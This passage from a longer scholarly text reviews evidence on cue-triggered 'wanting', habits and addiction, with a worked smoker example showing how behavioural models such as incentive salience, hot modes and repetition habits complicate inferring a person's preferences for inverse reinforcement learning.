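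Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have associated the lever with saltiness in particular, and that their brains must have combined this association with the new state of their bodies. A stored record that the lever was bad would not have been enough. Cue-triggered "wanting" can thus respond sensibly to new circumstances, which makes it harder to tell from ordinary desire. The two still differ, because in other experiments, rats in the same novel state often failed to perform actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it again. The cue could attract rats before they had learned that the salt was worth working for.

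### Rats that returned to a painful rod

An experiment by Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), reported in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, separated "wanting" from liking much more clearly. They put rats in a chamber with a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Ordinary rats touched it once or twice and then kept away, and many kicked bedding over it. In other rats, a laser stimulated neurons in the central amygdala whenever the animal came within two centimeters of the rod. These rats received an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched each time, but soon came back to sniff and chew the rod. When the experimenters blocked the way with a barrier too high to see over, the rats climbed it. They also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks.

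Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment to check whether the rats put up with the shocks because the laser felt good, or whether the laser dulled the pain. Stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a day, compared with fewer than two for the controls. Some of the stimulated rats would also work for the laser alone. Those that never did were still nearly as attracted to the rod, touching it about 14 times a day compared with 17 for the others. Any rat could have had the laser without the pain by staying close to the rod and not touching it, but none did. Nor were the rats especially attracted to a dummy rod that came with the laser but gave no shocks. As for pain relief, the stimulated rats often still flinched, and on a day without the laser they almost immediately began to avoid the rod.

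Expected pleasure does not easily explain this behavior. But as Nguyen and Berridge point out, the rats may have "wanted" the rod and not the shocks, much as other rats gnaw a lever that predicts food. The experiment also produced the effect with a laser, so it shows that such a separation is possible in a mammal's brain, not that it happens when someone sees a lighter.

### Addiction and dopamine medication

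The human evidence is less direct. Terry Robinson and Berridge point out in their review that people take drugs such as nicotine that aren't strongly pleasurable, and that many relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended. Neither pleasure nor the wish to escape withdrawal explains this well. They explain it by *sensitization*, in which repeated drug use makes dopamine-related systems in vulnerable people more reactive for months or years. This increases "wanting" without increasing liking.

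Some people who take dopamine medication for Parkinson's disease develop an addiction-like syndrome. This is useful evidence because they started the medication to treat a movement disorder, not to get high. In older studies, patients with electrodes near the striatum pressed a button almost continually to stimulate themselves. According to *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished paper by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, these patients showed little sign of enjoyment and mostly reported an urge to press again.

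Both cases suggest that raising activity in these systems can produce motivation without matching pleasure. But they involve unusual interventions in the brain, and the evidence about pleasure comes largely from what people said and how they looked. They also don't establish how much of a cue's effect on an ordinary smoker is due to incentive salience.

### A factor for the state of the body

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, describe these shifts by adding one number to a standard learning model. In the standard model, the learned value of a cue is the reward that comes with it plus the discounted value of what follows:

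$$V(s_t)=r_t+\gamma\,V(s_{t+1})$$

An animal can update this value only by experiencing the reward again. Zhang and colleagues introduce a positive number $\kappa$ (kappa) for the current state of the body and of the brain's dopamine-related systems. The cue's incentive salience, which the brain computes afresh at each encounter, is

$$\tilde V(s_t)=\tilde r(r_t,\kappa)+\gamma\,V(s_{t+1}),\qquad \tilde r=\kappa\,r_t\ \ \text{or}\ \ \tilde r=r_t+\ln\kappa$$

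If the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, $\kappa=1$ and incentive salience equals learned value. Appetite raises $\kappa$ above 1 and satiety lowers it below 1. Each kind of reward has its own $\kappa$, which is why the sodium-depleted rats went to the salt lever but were no more attracted to the sugar lever than before.

Multiplying a learned value by $\kappa$ can make a good thing better or a bad thing worse, but it can't make a bad thing good. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1.3 and $\kappa$ rises to 5. Multiplying gives −6.5, whereas adding $\ln 5\approx 1.6$ gives about +0.3, so Zhang and colleagues use addition for salt. They don't let $\kappa$ go negative, because this would reverse the order of similar rewards. If a whole group of foods turned disgusting, the former favorite would become the worst. Choosing between two formulas by situation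 makes the model easier to fit and harder to refute.

Zhang and colleagues tested the multiplying version on rats that had learned a sequence of a first cue, a second cue and sugar. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the second cue has a learned value of 1 and the first a value of 0.9. Because $\kappa$ multiplies only the reward that is about to arrive, doubling $\kappa$ raises the second cue's value to 2 and leaves the first's at 0.9. The experimenters either gave rats amphetamine or sensitized them with a course of it a month earlier, then recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a brain area that relays reward signals. The neurons' responses shifted toward the second cue, as the model predicts, without any new learning about the sugar.

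On this account, "wanting" can change without changing what the animal expects. Berridge and Aldridge describe incentive salience as a kind of *decision utility*, the weight an option has in a choice. This can differ from *predicted utility* (how good the person expects the option to be), *experienced utility* (how good it turns out to be), and *remembered utility* (how good the person later recalls it being).

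The model fits the smoker's numbers easily. If a cigarette is worth 3.5 to her and the discounted cough costs 4.5, smoking is worse than abstaining by 1 unit when no cue triggers salience. With a cue, the advantage of smoking is

$$3.5\,\kappa-4.5$$

and it equals +1 if $\kappa\approx1.57$. Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self would have exactly the same log-odds with a self-control cost of $\lambda\approx0.57$, since the formula is the same with $\kappa=1+\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues also note that their model has the form of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, here with $b=1/\kappa$, or about 0.64.

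Present bias alone can't explain the effect of a lighter on someone who already has cigarettes and matches. A self-control cost could explain it if the lighter made the cigarette more enjoyable, but economists disagree about what cues do.

### Hot modes and changed tastes

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) starts from three premises: addicts often use drugs by mistake, experience makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and they understand this and try to manage it. A cue may put the person into a *hot mode*. *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015), an outline of the paper, explains that in this mode people consume the drug whatever their preferences are. At other times the person is in a *cold mode* and chooses sensibly, which includes avoiding places where cues are likely. An early draft, *Addiction, Cognition,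 and the Visceral Brain* (2002), states explicitly that cues change how the brain represents the decision but not the underlying preferences.

David Laibson's cue theory of consumption (2001) reverses this last assumption. In his model, a cue that has repeatedly accompanied a drug raises the value of consuming it, much as the smell of dinner makes a person hungrier. One interpretation is that the body prepares for the drug when the cue appears, so going without becomes more unpleasant. The model extends rational addiction to cues. The person is forward-looking and consistent, and smoking around a cue is the right choice given how she feels when the cue is present.

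Both theories can produce the smoker's behavior. Suppose that in the cold mode abstaining is better by 1 unit, so she smokes on 27% of occasions through slips. If a lighter triggers the hot mode on 63% of occasions, she smokes on all of those and on 27% of the rest, for a total of 73%. Under the cue theory, suppose a lighter makes abstaining 2 units worse and changes nothing else. Smoking is then better by 1 unit, and she again smokes on 73% of occasions.

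| | Hot mode | Cue theory |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes with the lighter in view | 73% | 73% |
| Smokes without it | 27% | 27% |
| Benefit of removing the lighter | +0.46 | +1.00 |
| Benefit of leaving it there but taking her cigarettes away | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Smokes with the lighter in view if each cigarette costs her 2 units more | 65% | 27% |

Under both theories, she is better off without the lighter and would pay to avoid it, so her efforts to avoid cues are weak evidence that smoking is a mistake. The theories differ on what would help her when she can't avoid the lighter, such as at a party. Taking her cigarettes away beforehand would protect a smoker with a hot mode, but it would leave Laibson's smoker suffering from an urge that she could sensibly have satisfied.

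The price experiment could distinguish these two mechanisms, because someone in the hot mode ignores the price. But a smoker's response to price wouldn't show that her cigarettes are worthwhile. If the lighter added a motivational pull of 2 units that had nothing to do with how good the cigarette was for her, she would respond to the price exactly as in the cue theory, yet taking her cigarettes away would help her, as in the hot-mode column.

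Some cue-triggered behavior doesn't look like a mistake. *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior* models choice as a compromise between a hot self and a cold self, with cues giving the hot self more weight. In one of its examples, a picture of a starving child triggers a desire to donate. Someone who ignores famine until they see the picture might well think the cue improved their choice.

### Dividing up the smoker's log-odds

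To see what the researcher can and can't learn from the smoker's 73% and 27%, it helps to separate the possible contributions. Let $G$ be the advantage of smoking over abstaining according to her goals, her beliefs and the enjoyment she will get, when no cue is present. Let $S$ be any pull toward cigarettes that she feels even then. A cue may change both, by $\Delta G$ and $\Delta S$. With $\beta=1$, and assuming that the contributions add up, her log-odds of smoking are

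$$G+S=-1\quad\text{without a cue},\qquad G+S+\Delta G+\Delta S=+1\quad\text{with one}$$

Subtracting gives $\Delta G+\Delta S=2$, so the cue adds 2. To attribute all of this to incentive salience, the researcher must assume that $\Delta G=0$, meaning that the cue doesn't change the smoker's goals, her beliefs or how much she enjoys the cigarette. This would be false if, for example, she enjoys smoking more in company.

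Even if the assumption holds, it determines only the difference between the two conditions. The remaining −1 is the sum of $G$ and $S$, which could be −1 and 0, or −3 and +2. She may well feel a pull without a lighter in sight, because the time of day, the taste of coffee or a stray thought about cigarettes could act as a cue that the researcher didn't record. $S$ could even be negative if the pictures of diseased lungs on the pack repel her. $G$ and $S$ could then be +1 and −2, which would mean that her own goals favor smoking.

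The table lists four of the possibilities. Its last two columns show what she would do if a drug removed every pull and changed nothing else.

| Explanation | $G$ | $S$ | $\Delta G$ | $\Delta S$ | Smokes with a cue, on the drug | Smokes without a cue, on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cue adds a pull, and there is none otherwise | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 27% | 27% |
| The cue adds to a pull that is always there | −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5% | 5% |
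| The cue makes smoking more worthwhile | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Some of each | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 27% | 12% |

All four predict 73% and 27% without the drug. The difference between −1, a mild preference for not smoking, and −3, a strong one, matters a great deal for a smoker deciding whether treatment is worth the trouble.

### Which assumptions an experiment could test

The researcher can separate the pull from the goal value if a handful of assumptions hold. Experiments can test most of them, at least roughly:

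| Assumption | What could test it |
|---|---|
| Cues don't come with other reasons to smoke | Placing cues at random |
| Cues don't change what she believes about cigarettes | Keeping cigarettes equally available, and asking for her predictions |
| Cues don't change how much she enjoys smoking | Measuring enjoyment of cigarettes smoked with and without a cue |
| Cues don't change her goals | Using cues that bring no company or other benefit, which is only a partial test |
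| No pull remains without a cue, or its size is known | Drugs or brain measurements, if they isolate the pull |
| The pull and the goal value add up, and the cue doesn't alter how noisy her choices are | Varying the price and the cue together |
| The goal value, and not the pull, is her preference | No experiment |

Suppose the researcher tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to leave a lighter on the smoker's table. If the smoker's log-odds of smoking still rise by 2 when the lighter is there, the cause can't be that she tends to see lighters on stressful days. But randomization doesn't show how the lighter has its effect. The lighter might trigger "wanting", remind her how good a cigarette would taste, or make her think that smoking is allowed in the room.

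The assumption about beliefs may be reasonable for one evening and wrong over a year. In *A generalizable computational mechanism underlying the interaction between momentary craving and decision-making* (Kulkarni, Berner and colleagues, 2023), 132 people who drank alcohol or used cannabis chose repeatedly between two slot machines that gave either coins or pictures of their drug, and regularly reported their craving. In the best-fitting models, drinkers with a stronger craving learned faster from pictures of alcohol, while cannabis users with a stronger craving learned more slowly from pictures of cannabis. Craving also increased the apparent size of monetary rewards in both groups. Because the effect on learning differed between the two drugs, it is hard to say what craving does in general, but the results count against treating it as a pull that leaves learning and the value of everything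 else unchanged. Expectations also affected craving, so the influence probably runs in both directions.

Satiety is a weak test because both theories predict its effect. If "wanting" depends on the state of the body, a nicotine patch should shrink the effect of the lighter. Laibson's theory predicts the same result, because a cigarette does less for someone who already has nicotine in her blood. The salt experiment avoided this problem by putting rats in a state that was new to them, so they had not yet learned that salt was pleasant in it. A smoker, however, has been short of nicotine thousands of times and knows what a cigarette is like then.

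Drugs that act on "wanting" would be more helpful, as the table of explanations suggests. Some animal evidence suggests that an intervention can be selective. *Liking versus Wanting* describes work in which stimulating one part of the ventral striatum made animals enjoy food more without eating more, and stimulating another part made them eat more without enjoying it more. A pill is much less precise than an electrode, so it could change enjoyment when it was meant to change wanting. Suppose cues make smoking more worthwhile, as in the table's third row, and a pill meant to block the pull instead makes every cigarette 2 units less enjoyable. The smoker would cut down to 27% around cues, the same rate as if the pill had removed a pull. The researcher could catch this error only by also measuring the smoker's enjoyment or her smoking without cues, which would fall to 5%.

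### What a perfect brain measure would leave open

Current brain measurements can't divide the log-odds in this way. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, their dopamine neurons became less active than usual. In rats short of sodium, salt produced larger peaks of activity than sugar had. So activity in this system can rise because a reward has become more valuable to the animal. If a lighter triggers a burst of activity in the smoker's dopamine neurons, the burst could reflect a pull that serves none of her goals or a correct estimate that a cigarette is now worth more.

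Suppose a scanner solved these problems, correctly identifying the two systems and converting their activity into the units of the smoker's log-odds. It shows that her goals contribute −1 with or without a cue, and that the lighter adds a pull of +2. This rules out the cue theory and the standing pull. A doctor could then predict that a drug that blocks the pull would cut her chance of smoking around cues to 27%.

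The scanner still doesn't measure which number is her preference. The researcher could take the −1, reasoning that a goal she can state and plan around is more her own than an urge set off by a lighter. Someone who equates preferences with choices would take the sum, +1, and count the urge as part of what she wants. Either answer rests on a normative assumption. A more detailed scan would only describe the systems more precisely, and the researcher would still have to choose.

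The salt experiment is a good reason not to subtract incentive salience as a general rule. In the example with $\kappa=5$, the rat's learned value for the lever was −1.3 and the state of its body added 1.6. If we subtracted the 1.6, we would conclude that the rat really prefers to avoid salt, and a helper who acted on this would withhold what its body needs. We favor the cue-triggered wanting in the rat's case and the goal in the smoker's because we already have a view about what is good for each of them.

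The rule would also exclude too much ordinary behavior, because "wanting" and cognitive desire usually agree. A person who hurries across a station to meet someone they love is probably responding to a cue, and nobody would want an assistant to correct for the cue's influence.

If drug cues distort forecasts of a drug's value, as Bernheim and Rangel claim, the researcher has a factual reason to favor the goal. But in Zhang and colleagues' model, "wanting" can rise while predictions stay accurate. To test the two accounts, the researcher could ask the smoker, with the lighter in front of her, to write down how much she expects to enjoy the cigarette and then rate it afterwards. Forecasts that were too high only around cues would support Bernheim and Rangel. If her forecasts were accurate and she smoked anyway, the argument that she is mistaken would need some other basis.

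### Whether "wanting" is itself a kind of goal

Carruthers argues in *Liking versus Wanting* that "wantings" are goals or intentions, whereas the decomposition so far has assumed that a pull and a goal are different kinds of thing. He says "wanting" isn't a habit, because habits are tied to familiar movements, while an addict who usually injects a drug will happily snort it if there is no other way. It also isn't much like the urge to run from a bear, because addicts make long and elaborate plans. On his account, people can adopt a goal by imagining the options and choosing the one they like the thought of, but they can also acquire one directly, when the brain's reward systems activate it without any expectation that the result will be good. The distress of an addict who can't get the drug is then the ordinary frustration of having a goal blocked.

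Carruthers describes playing solitaire as a break from writing, deciding that the current game will be his last, and then finding himself starting another. He is bored, expects no pleasure from winning and doesn't dread going back to work, yet in some sense he must want to win.

He decided not to revise the paper after a reviewer pointed out how much it overlapped with *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, a 2013 chapter by the philosopher Richard Holton and Berridge himself. So the idea that "wanting" can drive flexible and deliberate action isn't fringe. Some of the animal evidence fits it well, since the rats that climbed a barrier to reach the shock rod overcame an obstacle to get to something out of sight. The rats that gnawed the salt lever fit it less well, because the lever wasn't salty and pressing it did nothing, so it is hard to name a goal that gnawing would have served.

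If Carruthers is right, researchers can't identify cognitive desires by checking whether a person plans or responds to her beliefs about how to get what she wants. A smoker who walks a mile in the rain to the only open shop may be pursuing a goal triggered by a cue. A researcher could still discount this goal because the smoker never adopted it for any good she saw in it. But that is a judgment about which goals deserve respect, and the same reasoning would discount the goal of a person who helps a stranger on impulse.

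Le Pelley, Watson and Wiers (2024), in *Biased Choice and Incentive Salience*, place the effect of cues earlier, in attention. On their *biased-competition* account, the things around us compete to become the target of our next action. Our intentions, our past rewards and how conspicuous each thing is all influence which one wins. The winner becomes our goal, which we then pursue flexibly. Someone who goes to a supermarket for strawberries may notice the logo of a favorite beer and come home with beer. A smoker who is trying to quit may pass an ad for her old brand and form the goal of getting cigarettes, while a nonsmoker hardly notices the ad.

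Their main evidence comes from a task in which people earn money by looking quickly at a diamond among circles. The color of one circle shows whether 10 cents or 1 cent is at stake. Looking at that circle cancels the payment, so the best strategy is to ignore it. People still look at it more often when its color signals the larger sum, so they lose the larger payment more often. In a study of 683 people, those whose attention was more easily caught were less likely to complete a month without alcohol. The task is good evidence that reward cues capture attention against a person's intentions. The link to drinking is a correlation, and other differences between the participants might explain it.

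This account suggests that when a lighter is present, the smoker often thinks of the cigarette and not of her plan to quit. The decomposition's assumption that cues don't change her goals would then be false almost by definition. But her long-term goals may stay the same throughout, with the lighter changing which goal is active at that moment. A researcher could therefore try to infer what she would choose with both the cigarette and the plan in mind, for example by putting a photograph of her children next to the lighter. If she then smoked on only 27% of occasions, that would suggest the lighter had been keeping her reasons to abstain out of mind. However, the photograph is also a cue, and it may add a pull of its own.

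The account and a hot mode also make different predictions about alternatives. If a cue makes a person smoke regardless of her preferences, offering her something else shouldn't help. Le Pelley and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose drugs much less often when they could have vouchers of modest value instead, and rats did the same when they could have the company of another rat. Programs that pay people to stay off drugs also work while they last, although a meta-analysis found no detectable effect six months after treatment. These results suggest that most drug use around cues remains sensitive to the available alternatives, which counts against a hot mode that usually overrides everything. A hot mode could still occur occasionally, and Le Pelley and colleagues allow that in exceptional cases a cue may trigger drug use with no goal behind it.

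## Detecting habits and removing their effect

A smoker who lights up with her morning coffee may do so out of habit, without feeling an urge. An urge can appear suddenly when the body's state changes, as it did in the rats that lacked sodium, whereas a habit builds through repetition. Because a habit depends on its context, not on the current value of its outcome, researchers can look for one by changing the context or the outcome's value and seeing whether the behavior continues.

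### Making the outcome worthless

The standard test for habits comes from *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and also received another food whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and others an aversion to the free food. They did this by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness, according to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). When the rats returned to the lever, those averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

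The lever produced no food during this test. If it had, even a rat pressing out of habit could have learned to stop because the food was now unpleasant. Without food, a rat can press less only if it connects the lever with the food and takes into account the food's current value. So these rats were acting toward a goal. In later experiments, rats with much more training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, which is the usual evidence for a habit.

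But a rat may also keep pressing a lever because it doesn't yet know that the food has become unpleasant. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one pairing of the sugar water with illness, the rats performed the second action less but the first as often as before. In another experiment, letting rats taste the sugar water again was enough to reduce the first action, which had looked like a habit only because the rats hadn't yet experienced the change in value.

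The test can also give misleading results in people. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue that if an experiment doesn't devalue the outcome properly, researchers will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. For example, someone who keeps working for chocolate after a large snack may do so because they still want chocolate.

### Five failures to create a habit

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to create habits in the laboratory by training people for longer. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 2 practice trials for each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode. On average, the students' responses to the signal for that electrode fell by 74%, while responses to the other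 signal fell by 2%. Longer training made no significant difference.

Two of the attempts repeated an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, the only earlier one that had succeeded. In the New York version, 64 people pressed buttons to earn M&Ms and corn chips, for either one day or three. They then ate one snack until they wanted no more. The three-day group had pressed about 8,600 times on average and the one-day group about 1,900, but both groups then pressed less for the snack they had eaten and more for the other.

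Another standard test changes the task so that responding prevents the reward instead of producing it. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) found that this test didn't reveal habits either.

These results don't show that people lack habits, since a few days of button pressing may be too little practice, or too unlike everyday life, to form them. But they affect how we should interpret the same tests in patients. People with addictions or obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for devalued outcomes. De Wit and colleagues point out that this may reflect weak goal-directed control instead of unusually strong habits. Either could explain why a smoker keeps smoking cigarettes she no longer enjoys.

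### A task with two steps

Researchers have also tried to separate the two kinds of control without devaluing anything. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 people make 201 pairs of choices. Each person first chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. On that screen the person chose between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so there was always something to learn.

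Trials with a rare transition help distinguish model-free learning from model-based planning. Suppose a person picks A, which rarely leads to the blue screen, but lands there and wins. *Model-free* learning strengthens actions that led to reward, so it favors A again. *Model-based* planning takes into account where each action will probably lead, so it favors B, which is more likely to lead to the blue screen. If the person lands there and doesn't win, the two predictions reverse. A purely model-free learner therefore repeats rewarded choices whatever the transition, while the effect of a reward on a planner depends on whether the transition was common or rare.

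The participants did some of both. Daw and colleagues modeled this by giving each first choice a weighted average of two values:

$$Q(a)=w\,Q_{\text{MB}}(a)+(1-w)\,Q_{\text{MF}}(a)$$

Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and the win raises the value of the blue screen to 0.6. A planner now values A at $0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.6=0.53$ and B at 0.57. If the win also raises A's model-free value to 0.6, B's model-free value stays at 0.5. With $w=0.39$, A's combined value is about 0.05 higher than B's, and B's is higher only if $w$ is above about 0.71. The researchers estimated $w$ for each person by finding the values of $w$, the learning rates and other parameters that made that person's whole series of choices most probable. The median across people was 0.39, or 39% model-based.

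There are several reasons not to read $1-w$ as the strength of a person's habits. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare describe one in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task*, an account of their 2020 study. They replaced the abstract instructions with a story that explained why each choice led where it did, and the evidence of model-free learning disappeared. They argue that many people plan with a wrong idea of the task and only look model-free. For example, someone might wrongly believe that A now leads wherever it led last time. If A led to the blue screen and they won there, they would choose A again to get back, and a model-free learner would also choose A again.

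This may not be the whole explanation, because a replication with 59 people and the same improved instructions again found a mixture. The task can also mislead in the other direction. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) showed that with some small changes to the design, purely model-free learners produce the pattern that usually indicates planning.

Addiction is also not clearly related to $w$. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports an average $w$ of 0.63 and no significant relationship between $w$ and the severity of alcohol use disorder.

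### Habits as repetition

Model-free learning may be the wrong model of habit. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* points out that model-free learning depends entirely on the value of past outcomes, whereas a habit is supposed to be independent of outcomes. In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that habits contain no values, and that doing something in a situation makes a person more likely to do it there again, whether or not it went well. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* provides some experimental support, reporting modeling evidence that people learned habitual sequences through repetition alone.

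For the smoker and her morning coffee, a choice model with a goal term and a repetition term is

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{smoke}\mid s)}{\pi(\text{abstain}\mid s)}=G+h\,\big[H_s(\text{smoke})-H_s(\text{abstain})\big]$$

$G$ is the advantage of smoking according to her goals, $H_s(a)$ is the strength of the habit of doing $a$ in context $s$, and $h$ is the weight of habit in her choices. Each time she acts, whatever the outcome, the chosen action's habit strength moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward 1, and the other's moves the same fraction of the way toward 0. *Fruit bats adjust their decision-making process according to environmental dynamics* uses a formula of this form for bats.

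Suppose she smokes with her coffee on 90% of mornings, which means log-odds of 2.2. Perhaps she prefers smoking by 2.2 units and has no habit. Or perhaps she prefers abstaining by 1 unit ($G=-1$) but has a habit with $h=4$. After many mornings her habit strengths will be about 0.9 for smoking and 0.1 for abstaining, so the repetition term adds $4\times0.8=3.2$ and the total is again 2.2. Her past smoking keeps the habit going. With the same $G$ and $h$, someone who had always abstained would smoke on fewer than 1% of mornings.

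To separate these explanations, the researcher could make each cigarette 3 units worse, perhaps by changing its taste, or have her drink her coffee somewhere new:

| Explanation | Smokes in the usual place | Smokes there when cigarettes are 3 units worse | Smokes in a new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers smoking by 2.2 and has no habit | 90% | 31% | 90% |
| She prefers abstaining by 1, and a habit adds 3.2 | 90% | 31% | 27% |
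| She prefers abstaining by 1, but a habit mostly replaces her goals | 90% | 83% | 27% |

In the bottom row, her goals have only a fifth of their normal weight in the usual place and the habit contributes 2.4, so making cigarettes worse has little effect. This fits *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, which reports that goals had less influence as people repeated an action. If a habit only adds to her goals, she responds to the worse cigarettes just as she would if she smoked from preference, and only her behavior in the new place reveals the habit. The failures to create habits in the laboratory are therefore evidence mainly against habits that replace goals.

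Failing to respond to devaluation also doesn't show that the habit was a mistake. Handwashing, for example, can be a strong habit and also what a person wants to do. If the smoker's goals had favored smoking by 1 unit and the habit had contributed 2.0, she would have smoked on the same 90% and 83% of mornings in the usual place, and on 73% in the new place.

Changing the context may change more than the habit. If she drinks her coffee in an office where smoking is awkward, she will smoke less whatever her preferences are. *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data* (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes a popcorn experiment that largely avoids this problem. People who often ate popcorn at the movies tended to keep eating it in a cinema even when it was stale. They ate less of the stale popcorn in a meeting room, or in the cinema when they used their non-dominant hand. Changing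 hands doesn't change the film or the taste of the popcorn, and an urge to eat shouldn't depend much on which hand they use. This is better evidence of a habit than any of the button-pressing experiments, although it relied on people's own reports of how strong their habit was.

### Gym visits and hand washing

Outside the laboratory, researchers can follow behavior for much longer but have less control over it. In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023), Buyalskaya and colleagues analyzed over 12 million observations of gym attendance and over 40 million of hand washing in hospitals. For each person, they estimated how well features of the context, such as the day of the week and the time since the last visit, predicted what the person would do. They counted a habit as formed when this predictability stopped rising.

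By this measure, the gym habit took about six months to form on average and the hand-washing habit a few weeks, according to Caltech's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*. The gym records covered over 30,000 people across four years, and the hospital records covered over 3,000 workers for almost 100 shifts. For 76% of the gymgoers, the time since the last visit helped predict the next one, and 69% were more likely to go on particular days of the week.

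But someone can be predictable without having a habit. A person who enjoys a Monday dance class will go to the gym every Monday, but will stop going on Mondays if the class moves to Tuesday. The study also tested how people responded to changed rewards, with mixed results. During a program that rewarded people for going to the gym, the more predictable gymgoers increased their visits less, as expected if habits reduce sensitivity to rewards, but they may also have had less room to increase their visits. In other tests, the researchers compared people's responses to changes in reward before and after a habit had supposedly formed, and found no evidence that habits made people less sensitive. The study is therefore strong evidence about how regular behavior becomes, but much weaker evidence that the behavior no longer serves a goal.

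### Rewards that depend on the past

Economists usually use "habit" to mean that past consumption changes how much a person values consuming more today, as in Becker and Murphy's account of addiction. Habit in this sense is part of what the person values, so a term for repetition belongs in the reward function and its effect should not be removed.

Such models can fit almost any behavior. Buyalskaya and colleagues describe Crawford's study of quarterly cigarette spending in 3,134 Spanish households. When the value of smoking could depend on the previous two quarters, 91% of households spent in a way that was consistent with some stable set of preferences, compared with 24% when it could depend on only one. However, the more flexible model would have rejected only about 20% of randomly generated data, so its fit is weak evidence that these households were following stable preferences.

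IRL researchers have recently built similar flexibility into their methods. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers *reward machines*, which track what has already happened and change the rewards accordingly. A reward machine could represent a smoker who values a cigarette only after coffee, or only if she hasn't just had one. The method searches for the most probable machine given the behavior, and it performed well when the inferred rewards were used to choose actions.

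Other methods let the reward function change over time. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) writes the reward as $r(s,a,t)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}w(t)$, where $\phi$ lists features of the situation and action, and $w(t)$ gives their weights at time $t$. A mouse in a maze might care about water early on and about shelter later. The method was first tested in simulations with known rewards, but real mice have no known reward function to compare the results with. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) and *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) also allow for more than one intention.

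Changing rewards can look much like habit. If the smoker with $G=-1$ and $h=4$ has $\eta=0.1$, a morning without a cigarette moves her habit strengths to 0.81 and 0.19 and lowers her chance of smoking the next morning from 90% to 81%. Another smoker might have no habit but go through long stressful and calm periods. She smokes on 95% of mornings in stressful periods, which make up 80% of the year, and on 70% in calm ones, so she too smokes on 90% of mornings overall. A morning without a cigarette suggests that she is in a calm period, and her chance of smoking the next morning is then about 80%.

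A researcher could tell the two smokers apart by taking away their cigarettes on randomly chosen mornings. The smoker with changing rewards would still smoke on 90% of the following mornings, because a random interruption is unrelated to her stress. The smoker with a habit would smoke on 81%, provided that being forced to skip a morning weakens the habit as much as choosing to skip one.

Even this experiment can't show whether the repetition term belongs to her preferences. A reward function that gives her 3.2 units for keeping to her usual routine predicts the same choices as the habit, including in a new place, where she has no routine yet. Someone who removes the term will conclude that she prefers to abstain and might suggest that she drink her coffee elsewhere. But if the routine is part of what she enjoys about her mornings, she would lose something she values by following that advice.

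## Learning biases from data, and the cost of assuming the wrong ones

The models of present bias, temptation, "wanting" and habit all depend on a guess about what separates a person's behavior from their preferences, and a wrong guess can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The likely cause is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their work will take. A researcher who assumes hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

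The obvious alternative is to learn the bias from data, along with the preferences.

### A neural network in place of the planner

Shah and colleagues replace the behavior model with a neural network. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy, roughly by computing values backward from the rewarding squares. Training adjusts the network until its policies match the person's. The researcher can then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the predicted policy matches what the person did on a new map.

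The no-free-lunch theorem implies this can't work if the network is unconstrained, so Shah and colleagues add assumptions. They assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also need something that ties the network to good planning, and they try two options. In one, the researcher knows the rewards on 7,000 maps, trains the network on those, and then infers the rewards on another 1,000. In the other, the researcher knows no rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and then the researcher adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

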